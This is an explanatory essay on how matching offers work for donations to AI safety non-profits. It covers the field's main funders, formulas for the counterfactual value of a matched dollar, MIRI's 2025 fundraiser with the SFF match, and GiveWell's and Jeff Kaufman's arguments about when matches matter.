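# Matched Funding and the Marginal Value of Donations to AI Safety Organisations

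## How AI safety organisations are funded and what a matching offer is

A matching offer, or match, is a promise by one funder to give a set amount for each dollar others give to a stated recipient. Universities, aid charities and public broadcasters have used such offers for decades. AI safety organisations use them too. In 2025 one of their main backers, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, began to award part of its money this way. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, of which about $9.7 million would reach the recipients only as other donors gave.

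AI safety organisations, most of them non-profits, try to reduce the chance that advanced artificial intelligence does great harm through misuse, accident or a loss of human control. Most have little to sell and rely on grants and donations. Their work varies. FAR.AI does technical research, much of it on how AI systems fail under attack and how to make them more robust. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) evaluates AI models. Its best-known measurement is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The Centre for the Governance of AI works on policy, studying how governments and companies could manage the technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, spent many years on mathematical research and now puts much of its effort into public advocacy for a worldwide halt to the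 development of AI that surpasses humans.

### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna started in 2011, and most of its money still comes from the couple. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* says the new name was meant to distinguish it from Good Ventures as it took on other donors (Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, a news outlet). AI is one of about a dozen causes it funds. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) put its total giving in 2025 at over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

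How much of this went to AI safety depends on what counts as AI safety. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving counted $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up institutions). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and had committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Manifund, which runs a donation platform and is a small funder itself, gives a higher figure for 2025, $409 million, in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. It added up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Those lists are incomplete. For example, they omit a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July 2026. A reasonable range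 for 2025 is therefore $350 million to $410 million, though the true figure may be higher.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) instead runs grant rounds in which part-time evaluators recommend amounts through a procedure called the S-process, and wealthy individuals then pay. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, funded the entire 2025 round. Moskovitz joined him in 2026, when evaluators in the main round recommended 115 grants totalling $63.13 million. Tallinn funds $34.10 million of this and Moskovitz $29.03 million. The table gives Manifund's figures for these and the other funders it tracks.

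| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
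| Four smaller funders together | about $7M | about $33M |

Many of these numbers are rough. Longview, which mainly advises large donors on where to give, stated a 2026 target of $200 million in hiring materials that it has since taken down. The Astralis figure comes from a job advertisement. Some rows overlap because one funder sometimes gives through another.

In the table, Coefficient's share of the total falls from about 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, and the combined share of the three largest funders falls from about 89% to 78%. The field is becoming somewhat less dependent on one source, but there are two reasons to discount the change. First, the 2026 total includes the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants in what it calls AI resilience, but by 1 November it had not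 published a list of them, and it has no application route for AI safety work. Without the foundation, Coefficient's expected share of 2026 giving is about 62%. Second, Moskovitz now pays for nearly half of SFF's main round and has put money into Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme modelled on SFF's, so funders with different evaluators can still draw on the same fortune. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

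Coefficient does not fund every kind of safety work, so some organisations have considerably fewer possible large funders than the table suggests.

Smaller funds exist partly to reach people and projects that the large funds would miss or reach late. Manifund lets donors choose among public proposals, and in 2026 it had moved about $7 million to about 167 projects by the start of November. By the same date, BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, almost all of them in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a standard source of grants to individual researchers, closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with a little under $1 million.

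Individual donors are harder to count. Many give directly to organisations, and the table excludes these gifts. Staff of AI companies are a growing part of this group because some hold shares that have risen enormously in value. Transformer reports that in February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began letting current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, and that all seven of its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Not every organisation accepts such donations; Astralis takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees.

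Grantmakers are also in short supply. In a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. An organisation can therefore go without a grant simply because nobody has had time to assess it.

An established organisation draws on several of these sources at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among FAR.AI's principal supporters for commitments made in 2025. SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI that year, a small amount compared with $30 million, and $719,000 of it was a match.

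### The parts of a matching offer

Suppose a foundation offers to match other donors' gifts to a small research institute 1:1, up to $50,000, if the money arrives by 31 December. In November, a donor gives the institute $100.

The match ratio, *m*, is the number of dollars the matching funder adds for each outside dollar. If a donor gives $100 at 1:1 (*m* = 1), the foundation adds $100 and the institute receives $200. At 3:1, the foundation would add $300 and the institute would receive $400. The ratio can also be below one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, which sets out the terms of its matching programme, includes worked examples with ratios from 0.25 to 4. At 0.25, the funder would add $25 to a $100 donation.

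The cap is the most that the matching funder will pay. If eligible outside donations come to *D* dollars and the cap is *C*, the matching funder pays

*m* × *D* or *C*, whichever is smaller.

The offer therefore runs out once outside donors have given *C*/*m*, which is $50,000 here. At 3:1, the same cap would be reached after about $16,667 of donations. If other people have already given $49,960 when the $100 arrives, only $40 of it is matched and the institute receives $140. If the $100 arrives after the cap has been reached, the institute receives only $100, even if the fundraising page still advertises the match.

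The match also has a deadline. If the donor's $100 had reached the institute on 2 January, the foundation would have added nothing. SFF goes by the date the money arrives, so a donation promised before the deadline but paid after it is not matched. Money promised before SFF announced the match still qualifies if it is paid between the announcement and the deadline.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) will not match money from itself, from the funders of the round, or from entities that those funders support. The recipient can also exclude donors, such as a large regular backer, if it wants to use the match to find new ones. Otherwise, individuals, foundations and companies all qualify. A donor doesn't need to have heard of the match, so an eligible gift may not have been prompted by it.

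SFF pays matching money quarterly, after checking the donations, and only when at least $10,000 is due for the quarter. It describes its pledges as a strong intention, not a legal agreement, so there is a small risk that a donor gives and the matching money never comes.

SFF intends to match whatever part of the target the recipient raises. Some conditional gifts depend on a threshold instead. When Lightcone Commons launched, its tentative list of funders included $10 million from Tallinn on condition that others gave $10 million. If such a threshold is strict, most individual gifts don't affect whether the large gift is made, but a gift that brings the total up to the threshold releases all of it.

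### Marginal value and counterfactual effect

The terms of an offer settle how much the matching funder pays. They leave open how much good the money does, and for that a donor needs to separate average value from marginal value. Average value is everything an organisation achieves divided by everything it spends. Marginal value, written *v*, is the good done by the next dollar it receives. Take an invented training programme:

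- The first $1,000,000 trains 100 researchers, at an average of $10,000 each.
- The next $100,000 trains 4 more, at $25,000 each.

The value of a new donation depends on what the organisation can do with the additional money, which may achieve less per dollar than the average in its annual report. Additional money can also achieve more than the average. A programme that is $20,000 short of what it needs to hire its only manager may do far more with the next $20,000 than with a typical $20,000 of its budget.

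Large funders also think in these terms. In its letter, Coefficient describes its traditional approach as "marginalist", meaning that it tries to shift money between causes until an extra dollar would do roughly the same good in any of them. It adds that many of its best grants were "deeply inframarginal", meaning that they did far more good than the last dollar it was willing to spend. An organisation that received some of the best grants in a funder's history can therefore still be only a middling place to give the next $100.

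Counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens if someone makes a donation and what happens if they do not. Return to the donor's $100 and the 1:1 match, and suppose that the foundation had privately decided to give the institute the whole $50,000 however much or little other people gave:

- With the gift, the institute has $100 from the donor and $50,000 from the foundation, or $50,100.
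- Without the gift, it has the foundation's $50,000.

The gift raises the institute's income by $100, because the foundation would have given the same amount without it. The institute's accounts may well record the foundation's money as a match.

A charity that tells donors "your gift is doubled" may be describing its receipts correctly but still give them the wrong idea of how much money their gifts add. If the matching foundation would have paid anyway, and another funder cuts its own grant by $40 because the charity's budget is filling up, a $100 gift leaves the charity only $60 better off. If the foundation instead offers a 3:1 match and would really have withheld its $300 without the gift, the same $100 leaves the charity $400 better off.

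How much good a match does also depends on what would otherwise happen to the matching money, which nearly always has some other use. AI Safety Camp, a remote programme in which newcomers to the field work in teams on research projects, had a 1:1 match from SFF of up to $110,000. It told donors that if it did not claim the money, SFF "would not spend the money for a while, and then spend it elsewhere". If so, a $100 gift brings the camp $200, but half of that is money SFF would later have spent on something else. What the match adds to the good done by the gift therefore depends on how much better or worse the camp uses that $100 than the later recipient would have.

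## How much extra money a matched donation brings in

The question here is how many more dollars the organisation ends up with if a donor gives one dollar instead of nothing. This leaves aside for now how much good the money does and what the matching funder would otherwise have done with it.

The donor's own dollar is the first. The matching funder may add *m* dollars, but these are extra only if they would not have reached the organisation otherwise. The chance of that is the trigger probability, *q*, so the expected extra matching money is *q* × *m*. The matching funder may also react later, for instance by making a smaller ordinary grant because the organisation now has more in the bank. Call that reduction *w*, per dollar donated. The organisation's expected gain from one donated dollar is then

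1 + *q*·*m* − *w*.

In a 1:1 match with *w* at zero, a donated dollar brings in $2 if *q* is 1 and $1.30 if *q* is 0.3. If the funder would pay the full match anyway, *q* and *w* are both zero and the dollar brings in $1.

### Other donors and the cap

Take again the foundation that matches gifts to a small research institute 1:1, up to $50,000. A donor gives $100 in November, when the institute has raised very little, and the foundation adds $100. Whether the foundation's $100 is extra depends on how much everyone else gives by the deadline:

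- If others give $30,000, the institute ends up with $60,000 without the donor's gift and $60,200 with it.
- If others give $70,000, it ends up with $120,000 without the gift and $120,100 with it.

When others give $70,000, the November donor has only claimed $100 of matching money that a December donor would otherwise have claimed. The donor's receipt would be the same either way. The effect of the gift therefore depends on the final total, not the total on the day it is made. If *D* is what everyone else will have given by the deadline and *C* is the cap, a small gift can trigger extra matching money only if *D* stays below *C*/*m*.

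Even then, the matching funder might have given the organisation the money anyway. Let *p* be the chance that other donors will use up the match by themselves, and *r* the chance that, if they don't, the funder would pay the unclaimed part regardless. Then

*q* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

If *p* is 40% and *r* is 25%, then *q* is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so a dollar given under a 1:1 match brings in an expected $1.45.

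Donors seem to assume that *r* is zero. Ben Kuhn, a writer on charitable giving, surveyed people about a $5 million match that Good Ventures had offered for donations to GiveDirectly, a charity that makes cash transfers to poor households. He asked them to suppose that GiveDirectly had raised $4.5 million, less than the cap, and to say how much more it would have received if they had given $10. Someone who thought Good Ventures would pay the full $5 million regardless should answer $10, and someone who thought it would pay only in response to donations should answer $20. Kuhn received about 60 responses, covering this match and two others. He reported in *Results from a survey of people's views on donation matching* that a strong majority thought the funders in all three matches would pay only in response to donations, and he advised anyone running a match to tell donors if that wasn't the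 case.

A higher match ratio tends to lower the trigger probability. For a given cap, donors use up the match sooner, so it's more likely that they would have done so without any one gift. Three offers that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made in 2025 illustrate the range. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley, told donors that SFF would add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million it raised, or $325,000 at most. (SFF's own list gives Lightcone a ratio of 0.25 and a cap of $500,000.) MIRI had a 1:1 match on $1.6 million. SFF also lists a 3:1 match of up to $270,000 for the Flourishing Future Foundation. The last three columns give the expected dollars per dollar donated, with *w* at zero.

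| Recipient | *m* | Donations that use up the match | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 0.125 | $2.6M | $1.00 | $1.06 | $1.13 |
| MIRI | 1 | $1.6M | $1.00 | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| Flourishing Future Foundation | 3 | $90,000 | $1.00 | $2.50 | $4.00 |

A dollar given to a 3:1 match that other donors are 90% likely to use up anyway brings the recipient $1.30 on average, less than the $1.50 from a 1:1 match that they are 50% likely to use up. A donor who compares two fundraisers only by their match ratios could easily pick the wrong one.

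The same reasoning applies when a funder gives only if other donations reach a threshold. Suppose a funder will give $10 million if other donors give at least $10 million, and nothing otherwise. A donor considering a $1,000 gift thinks the other donors' total is equally likely to fall anywhere between $5 million and $15 million. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that this total falls short of the threshold by $1,000 or less, in which case the gift releases the $10 million, so the expected extra money is $1,000. On average that is as good as a 1:1 match with *q* at 1, though the gift releases nothing 9,999 times out of 10,000. The expected extra money is close to zero if the other donors' total is almost certain to fall far short of the threshold, or to pass it easily.

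### When the matching funder makes up the shortfall

Jeff Kaufman's *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* (2015) describes a match where neither the matching money nor the donor's own dollar adds to the organisation's funding. A foundation finds an organisation with a funding gap of about $5 million. It could give the full amount, but it wants the organisation to find some small donors, so it offers to match donations 1:1 up to $2.5 million. It also plans to fill whatever gap is left when the match ends.

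| Small donors give | Organisation receives in all | Foundation's match | Foundation's final contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5M | $0 | $5M |
| $100,000 | $5M | $100,000 | $4.8M |
| $1M | $5M | $1M | $3M |
| $2.5M | $5M | $2.5M | $0 |
| $3M | $5.5M | $2.5M | $0 |
| $4M | $6.5M | $2.5M | $0 |

Up to $2.5 million, each donated dollar brings in a matching dollar and reduces the foundation's final contribution by two dollars. The matching dollar would have reached the organisation anyway, so *q* is 0. The foundation gives the organisation one dollar less overall, so *w* is 1, and the gain is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. In effect, small donors have given their money to the foundation, which can spend it on other things. Donations above $2.5 million are unmatched, but each dollar adds a full dollar because the foundation has no gap left to fill.

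Kaufman says most matches are less extreme than this. But donors rarely know what a funder will do if a fundraiser falls short, and even a moderate chance of a top-up matters. Let *k* be the chance that the matching funder will fill the gap. If it does, a dollar below the cap adds nothing; if it doesn't, the dollar adds 1 + *m*. The expected gain is

(1 − *k*)(1 + *m*).

With a 1:1 match, a 50% chance of a top-up reduces the expected extra money from a $1 donation to $1, the same as with no match and no top-up. With a 3:1 match, the chance would have to be 75% to reduce it to $1.

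Kaufman notes in a footnote that a foundation has misled donors if it planned all along to bring the organisation up to a fixed total, but not if it decides to be generous after a fundraiser raises less than hoped. In both cases, the foundation gives a dollar less for each dollar that small donors give.

### MIRI's 2025 fundraiser

In December 2025 MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years. It had turned to advocacy since the last one and did not know how many of its old supporters would fund the new work. It expected to finish the year with $10 million in reserve, having spent about $7.1 million (MIRI 2025). It wanted two years' spending in reserve, which was $16 million at its median 2026 budget of $8 million, so it was $6 million short.

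MIRI set the target at $6 million, with $4.4 million to come from donors and $1.6 million from SFF, which would match the first $1.6 million of donations 1:1. The deadline was midnight on 31 December. MIRI told donors it would receive SFF's money only if donations matched it, which is the information Kuhn wanted organisers to give.

The target and the match suggested opposite conclusions about *q*. To reach $6 million, donors would have had to give $2.8 million more than the match covered. Anyone who thought that likely should have put *q* near zero, because other donors would have given more than enough to use up SFF's money.

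Donors who discussed the fundraiser online in December worried about the reverse. At one point the total was $547,024 including matching money, so donors had given only about $273,500. One of them projected that this would reach about $368,000 by the deadline, which would have left more than $1.2 million of the match unclaimed. If that forecast was right, *q* was close to 1 and a $100 gift was worth $200 to MIRI. Another participant expected giving to speed up at the end of the year.

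According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), donors gave $514,853 in the 24 days before 25 December, or about $21,000 a day. Over the next week they gave $1,287,584, including $582,427 on the last day. That was about $184,000 a day, enough to use up the match, which required about $156,000 a day. Direct donations totalled $1,802,437. With SFF's money, MIRI had raised $3.4 million, about 57% of its target.

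Donors had therefore exceeded the cap by about $200,000, and SFF would still have paid in full if any one ordinary donor had not given. About 350 people gave, some 50 of them around $5,000 or more, so nearly every gift turned out to bring MIRI only its face value. That includes gifts made in the first week of December, which MIRI could properly describe as matched.

The margin may have been much smaller than $200,000, though. MIRI's first count, in January, was just over $1.6 million. It later added cheques posted before the deadline, employers' matching gifts and grants from donor-advised funds (accounts holding money that donors have already legally given to charity but can direct later). Some of this money arrived in early 2026, so it probably did not count towards the match under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rule on arrival dates. This makes little difference to someone who gave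 $100, but it could matter for a large donor. If eligible gifts passed the cap by only $10,000, losing a $50,000 gift would also have cost MIRI $40,000 in matching money.

Without the gifts made on 31 December, the direct total would have been at most $1,220,010, and SFF would have paid at least $380,000 less. Together, the donors who gave that day brought in at least 65 cents of matching money per dollar they gave, although almost none of them brought in any individually.

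Putting *q* near 1 in mid-December may have been reasonable even though the match was later filled, and MIRI itself was highly uncertain. Still, a straight-line projection was a poor way to forecast a December fundraiser. In 2017, MIRI had reached a $300,000 matching cap by 27 December, with four days of the fundraiser left (MIRI 2017). The forecast also tended to undermine itself, because news that more than a million dollars of matching money was about to go unclaimed gives people a good reason to donate, which makes that outcome less likely. MIRI says many donors rallied at the end to secure the full match. A donor who hears such an appeal needs to guess how many others have heard it too. Someone who thought the odds of reaching the cap were even would have valued a dollar at $1.50, which seems more defensible than $2.

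The size of the match is slightly uncertain. SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI but listed only $1,392,000 of this as a Matching Pledge. The other $215,000 was a speculation grant, made before the main round is complete. MIRI described the whole sum as conditional on donations, and SFF's totals include $880,000 of speculation grants that depended on matching, so the $215,000 probably depended on it too.

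### The gifts that came afterwards

MIRI missed its fundraising target, so it expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. But in January an anonymous donor offered the $2.9 million needed to reach the target, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

The $2.9 million looks a little like the top-up in Kaufman's table. By the January count, MIRI was about $2.8 million short of $6 million, and the donor's stated purpose was to close the gap. If the donor would have closed a gap of any size, then December's small donors added nothing to MIRI's income up to the $6 million target. Each dollar they gave below the cap, with its matching dollar, would have saved the anonymous donor two dollars.

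But that is a strong assumption. If donors had given only the projected $368,000, the gap would have been more than $5 million, and nothing MIRI has published suggests that the donor would have paid that much. It's more plausible that the donor would have given less if the gap had been smaller, since there would have been no goal to complete if December's donors had reached the target by themselves. The evidence for this is mixed, though, because the final count narrowed the gap to about $2.6 million and MIRI still reports a gift of $2.9 million. The donor may have settled the amount before MIRI finished counting, or may not have cared about hitting the target exactly.

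Moskovitz's $10 million was larger than the original target, so he cannot have been bringing MIRI up to $6 million. MIRI doesn't say how he chose the amount. He might have given more if the fundraiser had gone worse, or a good result might have encouraged him to give more than he otherwise would have. The order of events fits both explanations, as well as the simpler one that the December fundraiser made no difference to him.

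One participant in the December discussion had guessed that MIRI might have funders ready to step in if the fundraiser failed, but called this pure speculation. MIRI says the anonymous donor approached it in January, which is evidence against a prior arrangement. For a person deciding whether to give in December, any chance of a rescue, whether arranged or spontaneous, lowers the expected effect of the gift. *w* does not include this chance, because neither of these donors was the matching funder.

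### What would have happened without the donation, and without the match

During the fundraiser, someone who works part time for SFF said in the online discussion that the match was real, meaning that any money MIRI did not raise enough to claim would go back to Jaan Tallinn. Separately, they guessed that SFF would have granted "less, but not a lot less" if MIRI had never asked for a match.

Both claims can be true. A donation can cause SFF to pay even if SFF would have given MIRI nearly as much without a matching pledge. Once SFF has made the pledge, a donor can affect only whether MIRI claims the next dollar or Tallinn keeps it, so the relevant comparison is between giving and not giving with the pledge in place. The SFF worker's claim that unclaimed money returns to Tallinn implies that *r* was low, and MIRI told its donors much the same.

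The guess about an ordinary grant bears on whether MIRI ended up with more money because SFF offered a match instead of a plain grant. Suppose, for illustration, that "not a lot less" means a plain grant of $1.4 million, and that donors would have given the same amount either way.

| Donors give | MIRI's total with the match | MIRI's total with a plain $1.4M grant |
|---|---|---|
| $368,000 | $736,000 | $1,768,000 |
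| $1,400,000 | $2,800,000 | $2,800,000 |
| $1,802,437 | $3,409,437 | $3,202,437 |

On these figures, the match gained MIRI about $207,000, but would have cost it more than $1 million if the pessimistic projection had come true. A donated dollar could bring in $2 only because MIRI had accepted the risk of losing money that SFF would probably have given it outright. Donors did affect how much MIRI received, but much of their influence came from making an otherwise likely grant conditional.

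So a donor in mid-December was right to use the first column of totals to see how much one more dollar would change the total. But that column does not show that the matching programme brought MIRI an additional $1.6 million. The programme contributed the difference between the two columns, plus any donations that people would not have made without the match.

The claim that unclaimed money is returned is also better supported than the claim about what SFF would have granted without a matching request. The return is part of how SFF runs its pledges, and both parties described it the same way. The other claim is an SFF worker's personal guess about a decision nobody had to make in the 2025 round. The worker expected the answer to change, because SFF wants to reward applicants who ask for matches. The larger that reward becomes, the more of an organisation's grant will depend on its having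 asked for a match.

The same person also said that a poor response from donors might make SFF less enthusiastic about MIRI in later rounds, though it was unclear by how much. In that case *w* would be negative, because a donation in 2025 would slightly raise what SFF gave MIRI afterwards. A funder that treats other people's donations as evidence about an organisation may give more when they give more, although donors usually worry that it will give less.

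## What the matching money would have done otherwise

A matching dollar that a donation brings to an organisation can no longer go where it would have gone instead. Let *u* be the good it would have done there. A donated dollar does *v* of good directly, *v* being the marginal value of the organisation's next dollar. It also moves an expected *q*·*m* matching dollars to the organisation, and each of those gains *v* and loses *u*. A donated dollar is therefore worth

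*v* + *q*·*m*·(*v* − *u*).

Suppose *v* is 1 and the donor has a 70% chance of triggering a 1:1 match. If the matching money would otherwise have gone to something 80% as good, the donated dollar is worth 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 1.14. If it would have gone to something 10% as good, the dollar is worth 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.63. The dollar would be worth 2 only if it were certain to trigger the match and the matching money would otherwise have been useless. The table gives the value of a donated dollar at two match ratios, with *q* still at 0.7.

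| *u* | 1:1 match | 3:1 match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 3.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 2.89 |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

When *u* is above *v*, a matched gift does less good than an unmatched gift to the same organisation, because it diverts the funder's money from a better use. The loss grows with the matching ratio.

If the funder later cuts its own grants by *w* per donated dollar, that money goes back to its alternative use, so *q*·*m* in the formula becomes *q*·*m* − *w*. In Jeff Kaufman's example, a foundation plans to fill any gap left by small donors, so *q* is 0 and *w* is 1. The formula then gives *v* − (*v* − *u*), which is *u*. A small donor's dollar therefore does as much good as the foundation's next spare dollar, which could be a lot or very little.

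### Agreeing and disagreeing with the funder

Kaufman argues in *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* that *u* is close to *v* when a careful funder shares the donor's aims. His example is the Good Ventures match for GiveDirectly. Suppose Good Ventures really would have withheld $10 if a donor had not given $10. It would have spent the money in a later year on something it considered about as good. If it had thought GiveDirectly clearly better than its later options, it would already have given GiveDirectly more, until the next dollar was no longer better, and if it had thought GiveDirectly clearly worse, it would have given less. So a funder like this has made *v* and *u* roughly equal, by its own estimates, before it offers any match. Kaufman thinks Good Ventures can still offer one because it has no precise target for how much to give GiveDirectly, and because bringing in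 new donors is worth being a little less deliberate about when it spends the money.

The argument fails if the donor and the funder disagree, because donors judge by their own estimates of *u* and *v*. A donor who cares far more about people alive today than about future people may be glad to make Good Ventures spend $10 now instead of saving it.

In MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, unclaimed matching money would have gone back to Jaan Tallinn. If a donor was sure of triggering the 1:1 match and thought Tallinn would otherwise spend the money 90% as well as MIRI, a dollar to MIRI was worth as much as $1.10 without a match. An equally sure donor who thought that little except a campaign to halt AI development could help, and that Tallinn would spend the money only 20% as well, would have valued it at $1.80. The match is worth more to the second donor because they have a lower opinion of Tallinn's alternatives.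 They might also ask why someone who has funded the field for years disagrees.

### Illusory, coordination and influence matching

A fundraising page rarely gives a donor enough information to estimate *q* and *u*, but the funder's reason for offering the match is a clue to both. GiveWell's *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving* (2011) groups matches by the funder's goal.

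In illusory matching, the funder would have given the money anyway. GiveWell described its own opportunity to do this. Several people were planning six-figure gifts to the charities it recommended, and it believed they would almost certainly have let it present those gifts as matches. It expected this to raise more money but declined, because it would have been telling donors that they could double their gifts when they could not. It also considered looking for someone who would give only if others did, but everyone it could think of was willing to give regardless.

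Coordination matching happens when a charity needs a particular sum for a particular purpose. For example, a funder might privately promise $100,000 towards a $1 million project if the charity can raise the other $900,000. If the charity raises only $800,000, the funder pays nothing. Such a promise can be entirely real, but it makes a poor advertisement because it adds only $1 for every $9 from others. One reader compared this to the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which collects no money until a project reaches its goal. He warned of a fake version, in which a charity announces a goal that isn't tied to any purpose and keeps whatever comes in.

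In influence matching, the funder wants to support a charity and encourage others to give to it, so the funder commits to giving only if they do. A donated dollar therefore brings the charity a second dollar that it would not otherwise have received. GiveWell counts company schemes that match gifts only to certain charities as influence matching.

GiveWell guessed that illusory matching was the norm and coordination matching by far the rarest, but it had no data. A donor who regularly sets up matches disagreed in the comments, saying that the charities would have received something anyway, but that in every case the match's success had led the donor to give more than first planned. So a match can be partly illusory. If a funder would give $60,000 regardless and another $40,000 only in response to donations, 40% of the advertised $100,000 match depends on other donors.

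### The argument for ignoring matches

GiveWell advised donors who want to do the most good to pick the best charity and pay no attention to whether it has a match. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Donors usually can't tell what kind of match they are looking at, and most matches are probably illusory. Responding to one of those gains nothing.
2. A coordination match pays only if the whole sum arrives, so it isn't a dollar for each dollar.
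3. An influence match does bring in extra money, but it can pull donors from the charity they think best to one they think worse.
4. Donors who respond to an influence match reward the funder for attaching a condition. This encourages funders to turn gifts they would have made unconditionally into conditional ones.
5. Donors should therefore ignore matches.

The first two premises are good reasons to use a low *q*, but a donor who knows something about the particular match can make a better estimate than one that assumes the match is average. Donors to MIRI, for instance, had been told that unclaimed matching money would be returned.

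GiveWell's example for the third premise is a charity that the donor believes is at least half as good as a GiveWell recommendation, with a 2:1 influence match. At the low end, if the recommended charity has a value of 1 per dollar, the other has a value of 0.5. If the donor is certain to trigger the match, a dollar to the second charity is worth 0.5 + 2 × (0.5 − *u*). That exceeds 1 only if *u* is below 0.25, meaning that the matching money would otherwise do less than a quarter as much good as it would at the recommended charity. If *q* is 0.5, the second charity can only equal the recommended one, and only if the matching money would otherwise be wasted. So even a generous match rarely justifies switching to a charity half as good, though it could easily change which of two nearly equal charities is the better choice.

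None of this shows that a donor should ignore matches altogether. That conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which Vipul Naik, one of the readers who commented, rejected. He agreed that the large donor is trying to influence others, but wrote that the donor pays for that influence with exactly as much money as the influence moves. He compared the match to a supplier offering a charity 50% off, which would make the charity a better place to give, and said nobody would tell donors to disregard such a discount. He added that small donors benefit from the large donor's vetting.

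Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who wrote the post, accepted the comparison and agreed there was a short-run gain, but thought the harm to later funders' incentives might outweigh it. He treated vetting as a separate matter, and a colleague pointed out that small donors would learn just as much about the funder's opinion from a large public gift without conditions.

Naik's reply is convincing when the funder gives up something it values to influence donors, as a company does if it would otherwise have kept the money. A funder that would have given to the same charity anyway gives up nothing and puts the charity's money at risk, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) may have done with MIRI's. SFF's wish to reward applicants who ask for matches suggests the conditional giving that GiveWell feared. But there is no evidence that donors' responses to earlier matches caused that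 wish, and GiveWell offered no evidence that funders in general behave this way.

Karnofsky called the choice between short-run gains and long-run incentives a judgement call. He related it to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to choose the option that is better now or to be the kind of person others treat well because of how they expect that person to choose. One donor's refusal will hardly change what funders do, but a widely known habit of refusal might.

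GiveWell's practical advice is in tension with its fourth premise. It suggested that donors might "fight back" by offering an influence match of their own for the best charity they can find, and said it might do the same to neutralise other people's matches. If conditional giving is harmful because it spreads, offering more matches would add to the harm.

### Matches open to any charity

Kaufman's rule is less strict than GiveWell's. He would give weight to a match only if the funder matches gifts to any charity. An employer that does this usually spends its money on whatever its staff support. A donor who has found a charity many times better than the typical choice can treat *u* as close to zero. The same is true if the employer has no fixed budget for matching and would otherwise keep the money. GiveWell makes the same exception, since an unrestricted match doesn't push employees towards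 the company's favourites.

Elizabeth, a reader of GiveWell's post, reached a similar answer for the Big Give, a British Christmas campaign. As she understood it, a donor there offers a fixed sum to whichever of several charities can match it first, so one charity's gain is another's loss. She suggested valuing a matched dollar at the chosen charity's cost-effectiveness minus the sector's average, which is the (*v* − *u*) term with the average used for *u*.

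The rule works well for donors who know little about the funder, but it undervalues some matches and overvalues others. Under the rule, a MIRI donor who thinks poorly of Tallinn's alternatives would disregard a match that is worth a good deal in that donor's view. Kaufman allows for this by limiting his argument to cases where donor and funder have similar values. The rule would also give full weight to a fixed employer fund whose other users choose charities just as well as the donor does, even though *u* is high in that case.

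Fully general matches are the ones donors should value most, but Kaufman thinks careful funders should not offer them, because charities differ so much in effectiveness that much of the money would go to weak ones. He suggests that such funders give the money outright and then challenge others to do the same.

### GiveWell's "true" match

GiveWell tried a match with podcast advertisements in late 2019. Four donors put up $250,000, and gifts from 740 new donors used all of it. In 2020, GiveWell began offering matches regularly. The matches also let GiveWell see which advertisements worked, because donors had to go to a particular web page to claim the money.

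GiveWell's *Why you'll see more matching campaigns at GiveWell* (2020) promised a "true" match "to the extent possible". GiveWell planned to ask people who had shown interest in widening its reach for an additional gift that year. It would compare each offer with the person's past giving and with what it expected them to give in 2020, and tell them that it wanted only money they would not otherwise have donated. It would keep only as much as other donors had matched, either by asking the matching funder to wait until the end of the campaign to give or by returning any unmatched money.

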